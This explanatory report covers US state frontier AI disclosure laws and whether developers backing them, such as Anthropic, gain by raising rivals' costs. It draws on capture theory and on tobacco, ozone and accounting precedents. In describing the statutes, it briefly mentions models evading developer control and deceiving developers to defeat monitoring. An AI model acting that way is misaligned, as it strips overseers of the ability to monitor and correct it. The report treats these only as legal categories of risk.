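# Why some AI developers support frontier AI disclosure laws, and whether those laws raise their rivals' costs

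## The disclosure laws, the companies and the dispute over motives

Frontier AI disclosure laws are US state statutes that require developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. California enacted the first in September 2025, followed by New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. The laws apply to only a handful of companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publicly endorsed California's law. OpenAI and Google did not, and trade associations and some investors argued against it. People still disagree about whether Anthropic wanted a safer industry, an advantage over its competitors, or both.

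### What the laws require

Policymakers use the term "frontier model" for a small group of highly capable general-purpose models that could do unusually serious harm, such as mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Michelle Lopes Maldonado gives roughly that definition in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), and warns that the category is hard to define because a broad definition covers fairly harmless models. A definition can also miss dangerous models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, raised the problem of smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through more efficient training.

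All three states use computing power to define which models their laws cover. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together have yearly revenue above 500 million dollars, it is a large frontier developer, and most of the law's duties apply to it. Brookings, in *What is California’s AI safety law?*, estimated that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

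Legislators also targeted a narrow set of harms, which excludes biased hiring software and job losses. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

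Each of these laws is essentially a disclosure mandate, a rule that requires a company to publish or report information but doesn't tell it how to build its product. A rule requiring calorie counts on menus is an everyday example, whereas a legal limit on salt would regulate the food itself.

The central document is the safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework". In it, a large frontier developer describes how it tests models for dangerous capabilities, what protections it then applies, and how it secures the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine what the model does) against theft. The company chooses the tests and protections, but it must follow the framework it publishes. In California, failing to do so is a violation, and the attorney general may seek up to $1 million for each one.

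A safety framework covers the whole company, whereas a transparency report covers one model. A developer publishes the report when it releases the model. The report gives basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Developers send incident reports to a state office after serious failures, such as the theft of model weights that results in harm to people, or a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke that, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. These reports are exempt from public-records law, so some of the information disclosed under these laws reaches only officials. California's law also protects whistleblowers by forbidding developers to silence or punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Most of that protection covers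 only staff whose job is to deal with the risk of reportable incidents.

Legislators could have chosen stronger instruments. Under licensing, an agency must approve a product before the company may sell it, as with new medicines. Liability allows people who suffer harm to sue, and the prospect of paying damages is supposed to make companies careful beforehand. Brookings describes California's SB 53 as an alternative to relying on either. Independent evaluation would bring in outsiders to test how dangerous a model is, whatever the developer's own framework says. SB 53 obliges a developer only to describe its approach to using third parties and to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. On that wording, a developer that used none could say so and comply. Brookings goes further than the statute when it writes that frameworks must "include independent assessments". Illinois has since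 added a compliance audit, in which an outsider does not test the model's danger but checks whether the developer keeps to its own framework and to the law's disclosure duties.

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required yearly outside audits and capped penalties for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch". Some safety advocates thought it was too light. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the experts'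 statement that "Transparency alone is insufficient" to argue against stopping at disclosure.

### Three states, nearly one law

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, compares the three laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Bailey considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In outline the laws look like this:

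| Law | Signed | Who must comply | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) | 29 September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations), with most duties only for those whose revenue exceeds 500 million dollars | The first of the three, and the model for the other two |
| New York, RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) | 19 December 2025, with amendments on 27 March 2026; in force from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | An oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write further rules |
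| Illinois, SB 315 (Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act) | 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 2028 | Same thresholds | A yearly compliance audit by an independent third party |

New York's law has two dates because Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act after negotiating changes to it with lawmakers, then signed those changes three months later, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeal the earlier article and replace it with one whose main definitions match California's almost word for word. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the softer text to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

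Lawyers who advise companies on these statutes disagree about how consistent they are. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois law as an addition to "an emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice, since developers will offer the same models everywhere. The wording of the statutes mostly supports Davis Wright Tremaine's view. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, and New York has no whistleblower section. But all three states require a framework to cover the same topics, so a company that has written one for California has probably done most of the work for the others.

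The similarity between the laws may be deliberate. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes them as an apparently coordinated set. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the foundation of a national standard built up from state laws, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism". This makes it harder to infer a company's motives from its support, because a developer that backed a state bill in 2026 may have cared less about what the bill required than about whether it matched the laws the developer already had to obey.

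### The companies and the campaigners

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and have made safety a large part of its public identity. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google makes the Gemini models. Brookings reports that neither company opposed SB 53, though both stressed the importance of preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also develops models, and Brookings lists it among the companies subject to the law. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in 2023.

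Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm with large investments in AI start-ups. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for the firm, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, risk overstepping the Constitution's limits on state interference with interstate commerce. They say these bills impose costs far beyond the state's borders that outweigh any local benefit. Trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress lobby for many technology companies.

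Advocacy groups that work on AI safety or economic policy are on the other side. A California Legislature floor analysis lists three of them, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as the source of SB 53, meaning that they brought the proposal forward. It lists no company as a source. Whatever Anthropic hoped to gain from SB 53, it endorsed a bill that others had sponsored.

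### Why a company's support is hard to read

Companies usually resist regulation of their own business because compliance costs money and regulators and journalists can hold them to the commitments they publish. People have offered three explanations for why an AI developer would ask for a disclosure law.

On the public-interest reading, the developer supports the law because it expects the law to reduce harm to the public. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), makes a policy argument that such a developer might accept. Officials face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which rules that come too early may entrench ineffective policies and rules that come too late may leave society exposed. Disclosure is a way to gather evidence in the meantime, so that later rules can be based on it. The argument stands on its own merits, but one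 member of the report's writing group has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI.

A less flattering account is what the economist Bruce Yandle called "bootleggers and Baptists". The name refers to laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists wanted these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers made money from them because the legal shops were shut. Here the safety groups would be the Baptists and a developer that expects the law to hurt its competitors would be the bootlegger, though the two need not conspire.

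Regulatory capture is a more serious charge, that an industry has steered regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Politicians have also made this charge against opponents of regulation. The Daily Herald reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, he said there was no similar federal law because many in Washington were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no rules.

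Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 does little to show which account is right, because the law required little that was new to the company. Brookings notes that the requirements largely matched what Anthropic was already doing, and the California Legislature included a finding in the act that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily. A company would want its competitors to keep safety frameworks whether it believed in them or merely wanted those competitors to bear a cost it had already paid. Stronger evidence has to come from bills on which a company's convictions and commercial interests conflict, especially proposals that would cost the supporter itself a good deal.

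Why a company supports a disclosure law and whether the law raises its rivals' costs are separate questions. Evidence of motive includes what the company said, what it lobbied for and what it was willing to give up. Assessing the effect on rivals requires looking at which companies the law covers, what compliance costs each of them, and whether any of them changes its plans as a result. A developer could back a disclosure law because it sincerely fears catastrophe, and the law could still impose a real expense on a less prepared competitor. Another could back the same law to hurt a start-up and achieve almost nothing, because the start-up falls below the law's thresholds.

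California's legislators say in the act that they meant to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". If they succeeded, the rivals whose costs could rise are mainly other very large companies, rather than the newcomers that incumbents are usually accused of shutting out. Some venture investors doubt that the thresholds protect smaller companies that well. Brookings reports that they worry start-ups will pay indirectly, because companies outside the law will come to be expected to comply too.

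A supporter's motive doesn't settle whether a law is good, and the same applies to opponents' arguments. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, but that doesn't weaken its constitutional argument. A company may also have more than one motive. Its founders might support a law because they fear a catastrophe, while its policy team supports it because they fear a harsher bill next year.

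## How a regulation can profit a company that must obey it

A rule that costs a company money can leave it better off if the rule costs its competitors enough more. Economists worked out the theory in the 1970s and 1980s, using oil refineries, trucks and liquor stores as examples. The theory applies less easily to disclosure laws, because the cost of writing reports differs from the costs in the standard models.

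### What an industry can want from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler challenged the view that governments regulate mainly to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation for themselves and it operates "primarily for" their benefit. The state can compel people, which no company can do. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power: to obtain cash subsidies, control the entry of new competitors, hinder substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and fix prices.

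Stigler thought control over entry was usually worth more to an industry than a cash subsidy, because newcomers would arrive to claim a share of the cash. He explained the quotas on imported oil, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, in this way. Existing refiners would have had to share a cash payment with every new refinery. He also pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

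Stigler's most detailed evidence on regulation between competing industries concerns trucks, which began to take short-distance freight from the railroads in the 1920s. By the early 1930s every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits were tighter where railroad hauls were short, because trucks competed best over short distances. This pattern fits the railroads' interests well, but it doesn't show that they obtained the limits in each state.

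Stigler also observed that small firms have more influence over legislators than over a market. The oil quotas favored them by letting the smallest refineries import 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent. An industry may therefore have wanted a rule even if it is lenient toward small companies.

People now cite Stigler's article as the origin of capture theory, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it. The economist Sam Peltzman later took a less absolute position, accepting that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still favor large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). For instance, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established drug company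 can bear that cost more easily than a small one.

### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler mostly treated an industry as a single interest facing its customers or another industry. AI developers disagree with each other about regulation, so a theory in which a company gains at the expense of its direct competitors is more useful here. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) provides one. The paper, which is about antitrust law, compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss until its competitors give up and then tries to recover the money. Raising a competitor's costs doesn't require selling at a loss. The competitor sells less straight away, and the other company can raise its price or take market share even if nobody goes out of business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually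 costless to the predator".

Often, though, the rule raises the supporter's costs too. Salop and Scheffman worked out when it gains anyway, using a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm serves whatever demand remains after the fringe has sold its output. When the fringe's costs rise, the fringe supplies less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell its old quantity for more than before. Call that increase in price ΔP, and call the increase in the dominant firm's average cost per unit ΔAC. The firm gains if

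ΔP > ΔAC, at its original level of output.

Scheffman and Higgins add in *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs* that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a firm that fails it at its old output might still profit at a different one. The supporter will gain little if customers can easily switch to something else, such as a model from a developer the law doesn't cover, because that limits how far the price can rise.

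A market with just two firms makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Both sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce given what the other produces, which economists call Cournot competition. The price is 100 minus total output. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂ at unit costs c₁ and c₂, the first firm's profit is

(100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁) × q₁.

For any given q₂, this is highest when q₁ = (100 − q₂ − c₁) / 2. The same holds for the second firm with the subscripts swapped, and solving the two equations together gives

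q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3.

At that output, the firm's margin on each unit equals the number of units it sells, so its profit is q₁ squared. When each unit costs 10 to produce, each firm sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 900.

If a rule adds 1 to the first firm's unit cost and 4 to the second's, the price rises to about 41.67. The first firm sells slightly more than before, about 30.7 units, and its profit rises to about 940. The second sells about 27.7 units and earns about 765. The first firm gains even though each unit costs it more to produce, and part of that gain comes from the higher price its customers pay.

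The formula for q₁ shows how lopsided the rule has to be. A firm's own cost counts twice in it and the rival's cost counts once, so the first firm's output and profit rise only if

increase in c₂ > 2 × increase in c₁.

If the rule added 2 to the first firm's costs and 4 to its rival's, the first firm's profit would not change. If it added 4 to both, each firm's profit would fall to about 822. The factor of two is specific to this example. In the dominant-firm market, if the small competitors can readily expand or shrink their output, the price rises by the full increase in their costs, and the dominant firm gains as long as its own average cost rises by less than the price does.

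### Why the bootlegger needs the Baptist

In the example, the first firm gains about 40 and the second loses about 135. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) models lobbying as a kind of auction in which each group of producers will spend up to the amount it stands to gain or lose. The second firm would therefore outbid the first and stop the rule. The bidding excludes consumers and everyone else outside the industry, which the paper calls an extreme assumption. The model suggests that a company trying to burden a rival of similar size would often need help from people with other reasons for wanting the law.

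Bruce Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* gave such coalitions their name. In it, he recounts joining the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and occasionally feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them. He concluded that such coalitions succeed most often when a widely shared public concern, like alcohol, has a "solution" that also moves money from one group to another.

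Yandle's later essay, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, calls the theory "perhaps novel but crude". One difficulty is that supporting the law doesn't by itself identify a company as a bootlegger, because a company can also hold the Baptists' view.

### Disclosure is mostly a fixed cost

In the two-firm example, the cost of the rule rises with every unit sold, whereas the cost of a disclosure mandate mostly doesn't depend on sales. A developer needs roughly the same staff to write a safety framework whether it has a million customers or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that compliance costs are typically independent of output, and that earlier work on raising rivals' costs had concentrated on costs that vary with output.

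A fixed cost gives a company no reason to change how much it sells or what it charges. If a reporting rule costs each firm in the example 50 a year, each still sells 30 at a price of 40 and now earns 850. Unequal costs alone aren't enough to make the rule's supporter richer. If the rule costs the first firm 50 and its rival 200, the rival still sells as much as before, so the first firm gains no customers and earns 50 less.

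The result changes if the cost drives a competitor out or keeps one from entering. A single firm in the same market would sell 45 units at a price of 55 and earn 2,025. If a rule imposes a fixed cost of 900 on each firm, neither can make a profit while both remain. If the second firm leaves, the first earns 1,125 (2,025 minus 900), more than the 900 it earned without the rule. Hviid and Olczak show that a firm can profit from backing such a rule in a wide range of markets, even if the rule costs it as much as its rivals or more, and even if it is somewhat less efficient than they are.

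In their two-firm model, with the numbers used here, the strategy is also profitable only for fixed costs between about 506 and 1,125. Above 1,125, the cost exceeds what the first firm would gain from becoming a monopolist. Below 506, the second firm would stay, because it could cover the cost even if the first produced a monopolist's output. Between 506 and 900, the second firm leaves only if it expects the first to stay and expand. Hviid and Olczak argue that it should expect this, since no firm would raise its own costs and then quit. Even a cost of 506 is more than half of the 900 that the second firm used to earn.

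Disclosure probably costs an AI developer far less than that. If compliance cost $5 million a year, to use an illustrative figure, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 0.01 percent for one with $50 billion. The smaller company would have a fair complaint, since its cost relative to revenue would be a hundred times higher. But if it keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, compliance would take a tenth of that profit, which is unpleasant but not a reason to close. A company with thin margins or impatient investors might be more vulnerable, and one below the revenue threshold is exempt from most of the duties.

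The cost may not be entirely fixed, because developers have to follow the frameworks they publish. A demanding framework may require weeks of testing before each release, an expense that grows with the number of models. For a company that competes by releasing models quickly, the delay could do much more harm than the salaries of its compliance staff. However, developers write their own frameworks, so a company that wants to move fast can promise less testing.

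Companies that don't exist yet are the easiest to exclude. Salop and colleagues call keeping out newcomers a "better buy" because a potential entrant has less to lose than an established firm, which will fight hard to stay because it has already spent money it can't recover. The entrant will therefore spend less to defeat a rule that would keep it out. A company using regulation to limit competition would therefore prefer a law whose costs fall on newcomers.

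### Other reasons to support a law

Hviid and Olczak warn officials that firms that seem to argue against their own interests may be hoping for fewer competitors. The warning is reasonable, but this behavior has at least four other possible explanations.

One is the wish for a level playing field. A developer that tests its models carefully spends money and time that a less careful competitor saves, and it may fear having to cut its own testing to keep up. A law that holds everyone to the same standard removes that pressure. The two-firm example can represent this too. Suppose proper safety work adds 4 to the cost of each unit:

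| Who pays for the safety work | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 900 | 900 |
| Only the first firm, voluntarily | 747 | 982 |
| Both firms, because of a law | 822 | 822 |

If the first firm already does the work, the law adds no costs for it and raises its profit by about 75, while its rival loses 160. The first firm endorses the law and gains the same amount whether it wants to stop competitors from profiting by cutting safety or simply wants them to have higher costs.

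A disclosure mandate can also profit a company that supports it when a rival publishes less than that company does, so the endorsement alone doesn't show whether the company's motive is profit.

A company's other behavior might reveal its motive. Suppose the second firm finds a way to do equally good safety work for 1 per unit instead of 4. The first firm's gain from the law then shrinks from about 75 to about 18. If the first firm wanted equal safety, it still has what it asked for, but if it wanted to burden its rival, it might push for a more expensive rule. If the first firm cared only about the profits in the table, it would do better to stop its safety work and earn 900 than to lobby for a law and earn 822. For it to prefer the law, it must have another reason to keep doing the work, such as conviction, fear of an accident or customers who insist on it.

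A company may also support a mild law to head off a harsh one. It then compares the mild law with the one it expects later, since having no law may not be a realistic option. Suppose a hypothetical developer sees a 30 percent chance of a strict law that would cost it $50 million, which is an expected cost of $15 million. If a disclosure law costing $5 million lowers that chance to 10 percent, the expected cost of the two laws together is $10 million, and the developer should endorse the disclosure law even if its competitors benefit just as much.

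Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. Olney wrote that the commission created by the act satisfied the public's demand for supervision, though its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would protect the railroads from "hasty and crude legislation". Scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted. Similarly, an AI company's internal memo about forestalling regulation would show a motive, but not whether the law turned out to be nominal.

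Reputation is a simpler benefit. Customers, officials and prospective employees may prefer a developer that seems responsible, and a company can impress them at little expense by endorsing a law that requires what it already does. The law can also make the company's promises more believable, since in California a large developer that breaks its published framework risks a penalty. Neither benefit requires a competitor to lose anything. If reputation were the main motive, the company would probably support the law most strongly in public and might lobby quite differently in private.

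Finally, the company may believe the reasons it gives for supporting the regulation. Most victims of a catastrophe would be people outside the company, so a developer that considers only its own losses will spend too little on preventing one. Economists call this a market failure, and it is a standard reason for regulation. People at an AI company can understand this argument, and they may also worry about what their competitors will build. Salop and colleagues accept that a rule may both correct a market failure and enrich some producers, so evidence that a rule does one of these is not evidence that it fails to do the other.

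A company that is sincerely concerned about safety might still oppose a strict bill. It might think the bill is badly drafted, or believe that its own survival matters for safety, though that belief also serves its interests. Supporting a bill that costs the company more than its rivals wouldn't prove sincerity either, because the company may fear something worse.

### What it takes to prove capture

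Carpenter and Moss argue that people diagnose regulatory capture far too easily. Stigler thought researchers should deduce the real purpose of a law from its effects, by looking carefully at who gained and who lost. The trouble is that every regulation moves money around, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss don't accept a motive as sufficient evidence either. They want a claim of capture to establish all of the following:

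1. An account of the public interest that others could test and show to be wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book in New Rambler Review, calls the definition behind this standard "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new trunk airlines, comes closest to meeting the standard, but even there they find proof of the industry's role elusive. They accept that their approach may miss some real cases of capture, but consider false accusations the more common error at present.

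To meet the test for California's SB 53, an accuser would have to describe the law California should have passed, show that SB 53 departs from it in the industry's favor, and trace the difference to something a developer did. Anthropic's endorsement doesn't establish any of this, especially since advocacy groups brought the bill forward. Drafts, amendments and records of meetings would be much better evidence.

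Capture can also weaken regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture". In one of their examples, federal banking agencies preempted state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s by ruling that the laws did not apply to the national banks and thrifts the agencies supervised. Companies that want a federal law to displace state AI laws could therefore be accused of capture, just like companies that endorse the state laws, and the accusation would require the same proof. Even proven capture does not always justify repeal, because in what Carpenter and Moss call "weak capture", special interests have made a regulation worse but the public is still better off with it than without it.

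Scheffman learned a similar caution as a young economist at the Federal Trade Commission. The agency suspected the large oil companies of buying up crude oil to squeeze independent gasoline sellers, and asked him to find a theory that would support the case. There was fairly good evidence of motive, because the companies worried about the independents throughout their documents and hinted at plans to shut them out. But the expected harm had not happened. The independents' market share was growing, in large part because the big companies were selling them fuel.

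### Four questions for each bill

The AI bills differ in ways that make some motives more plausible than others. Four questions help to bring this out.

- **Does it cost rivals more than the supporter?** If not, raising rivals' costs is a poor explanation, unless the bill would push a competitor out or keep one from entering. If it does, a level playing field remains just as plausible. The type of cost matters too, since a fixed cost has to be very large to change competition.
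- **Does it go beyond what the supporter already does?** Endorsing one's own existing practice is cheap and fits almost any motive. A company that accepts new duties gives something up, which is better evidence of concern for safety, though it may be accepting them to avoid a stricter bill.
- **Does it exempt entrants?** New companies are the cheapest competitors to exclude, so an exemption for them removes much of the opportunity. It doesn't remove all suspicion, because legislators may insist on sparing small firms in a law that still favors one large company over another.
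- **Does it reduce the supporter's legal exposure?** A liability shield or the removal of stricter state laws can be worth more to a developer than any harm to a competitor. If a bill combines disclosure with such protection, the protection may be the reason for the support.

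## What earlier laws on tobacco, ozone, accounting and privacy did to competition

The AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on competition, but researchers have had years to study older laws that raised the same suspicions. Philip Morris campaigned for federal regulation of cigarettes, and the chemical company DuPont eventually supported a treaty against one of its own products. Large companies also did better than small ones, at least for a time, under an American law on company accounts and a European law on personal data, though accounting scandals and privacy worries led to those two laws, not a company's request.

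### A cigarette company asks for regulation

Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette company, fought supervision by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) up to the Supreme Court, but in February 2000 it began asking for FDA regulation. *Thank You for Regulating*, an article in the *Administrative Law Review* written before the law passed, describes how the change confused both supporters and opponents of regulation. Some public-health advocates believed the company had legitimate reasons, while cynics thought it was only serving its own interests.

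Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009, after similar bills passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009). *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, an analysis of the earlier versions, describes them as an attempt to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris. Those versions went much further than a disclosure mandate: companies would have to register every year, accept regular inspections, and get the FDA's approval for any new product unless it was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

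Philip Morris publicly gave three reasons for supporting the bill, according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*: the country had no national manufacturing standards, counterfeit cigarettes put honest sellers at a disadvantage, and companies needed guidance on what they could claim about less harmful products. R.J. Reynolds, a smaller rival, lobbied against the bill. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, it objected that it could lose many of its ways of communicating with adult smokers, and so of competing for them. A convenience stores' association complained in the same article that Philip Morris had helped draft the bill behind closed doors.

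Reynolds had a point about advertising. If no company can advertise much, smokers will tend to stay with the brands they know, and Philip Morris owned the best-known one. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids reported that Marlboro's share of the US market rose from just over 10 percent in 1971 to more than 40 percent in 2005. Bob Levy, chairman of the free-market Cato Institute, told Investor's Business Daily that new rules would "lock in Philip Morris' market share". The Campaign, one of the Baptists in Yandle's terms, still wanted the FDA to have the power, though a spokesman conceded that the bill could strengthen the position of Philip Morris, the bootlegger.

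Later market shares are consistent with Levy's prediction but don't prove it. Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, had over 50 percent of the US cigarette market, according to Levy, Thirlway and colleagues (2023) in *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?*. Five companies held 95 percent of it in 2022, according to *Mapping of US tobacco industry*. But the major companies already had over 90 percent by 2004, and Marlboro was gaining market share long before the act. A 1998 legal settlement with the states had also closed most traditional advertising channels, so it is hard to tell what the 2009 restrictions added.

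Evidence from other countries is more direct. Mirza (2019), in *Advertising Restrictions and Market Concentration in the Cigarette Industry*, compared countries that banned tobacco advertising between 2001 and 2017 with countries that didn't. The study used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares, so a monopoly scores 1 and a market of many small firms scores close to 0. Bans raised the index by 0.06, or 13 percent of its average of 0.44. Comprehensive bans had a stronger effect than limited ones, which had little or none. The American restrictions may be closer to the limited kind, because they left companies free to compete on price. In 2019, price discounts made up 93.4 percent of the industry's spending on advertising and promotion, according to *Trends in Overall and Menthol Market Shares of Leading Cigarette Brands*.

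The rule on new products had a plainer effect. A cigarette on sale in February 2007 could stay on sale, but anything newer had to go through the FDA. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *New Tobacco Products* (2013) that the FDA had received about 3,800 submissions by January 2013 and had not finished reviewing most of them. Nearly all the applicants chose to argue that their product was substantially equivalent to an old one. In its first decisions, announced that June, the FDA allowed two products and refused four, and companies had withdrawn applications for another 136, according to NAQC (2013), an association of services that help smokers quit. Three years after the first submission, the FDA had made final decisions on 17 of 3,788, according to Convenience Store News' *New Report Highlights Shortcomings in FDA Review Process*.

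The delay arose partly because the FDA had to hire and train reviewers, and the agency later reported that it had no backlog of new regular applications. While the queue lasted, it favored companies that already sold popular brands. It also held up Philip Morris's new products, but a market leader has less need of new products.

New competitors entered through e-cigarettes, on which US regulators placed few limits before 2020. Levy and colleagues describe how independent companies built the American market for these devices, which were easy to make and could be sold online without paying for shelf space. One start-up product, JUUL, went from 9 percent of e-cigarette sales in conventional shops in June 2017 to 77 percent by December 2018. Over roughly the same period, the cigarette companies' combined share of those sales fell from 78 to 25 percent, and Altria paid a surprisingly high price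 for a large stake in JUUL. The act had given Altria little protection against this lightly regulated substitute.

### DuPont and the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once widely used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit CFCs. DuPont told Congress that it had invented them and was the largest supplier at the time, so it had the most sales to lose.

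DuPont resisted deep cuts for a long time. In early March 1988, after the treaty, its chairman wrote that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*). Later that month, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. A teaching case from the business school INSEAD (2026) presents this decision as the end of nearly two decades of wavering.

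*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's pursuit of its economic interests helped to shape the treaty. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international limits offered DuPont and a few other producers the chance of new and more profitable markets in substitutes. Customers have little reason to buy an expensive substitute while the old chemical remains cheap and legal, so a producer with a substitute needs a limit on the old one. A treaty also serves that producer better than a purely American rule, under which foreign companies could keep selling CFCs elsewhere. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme, similarly said in 1990 that he thought the industry had supported the treaty because CFCs were out of patent and a worldwide schedule gave every company the same chance to sell newer, more profitable compounds.

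DuPont told Congress that it had sought to understand the effects of CFCs, responded to "rapid advances in the science" and developed alternatives. The timing gives this account some support. Between the chairman's letter and the announcement, an international panel led by NASA reported that ozone had declined over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Profit from substitutes alone would not easily explain why the company was still arguing against dramatic cuts a few weeks before the announcement.

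The two accounts are compatible, however. Maxwell and Briscoe themselves give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and to the threat of domestic regulation. Smith (1998), analysing DuPont's ethics, concludes that the company changed its position as the facts and their interpretation changed, but judged them with its shareholders' interests foremost. On that view, the science determined when DuPont acted, and the prospect of selling substitutes made acting affordable. It is much harder to say what the company would have done with the same science but no substitute. Falkner (2005) also questions how much power corporations had over ozone policy, since a company can profit from a treaty without having shaped it.

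The CFC phase-out eventually helped the ozone layer heal, whatever DuPont's motive for supporting it. A regulator who rejected that support as self-interested would have made a bad mistake.

### An audit duty with an exemption for small companies

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act most resembles an AI compliance audit among these older rules. Congress passed the act in 2002 after major financial reporting failures at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404(a) requires the managers of every publicly traded company to assess its internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. Section 404(b) then requires an outside auditor to test those controls and report on the managers' assessment.

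Many companies are exempt from the auditor requirement. The exemption covers companies with a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders hold) below $75 million, and somewhat larger companies with revenue under $100 million. Companies that have recently gone public are also exempt for up to five years if their revenue is below $1.235 billion.

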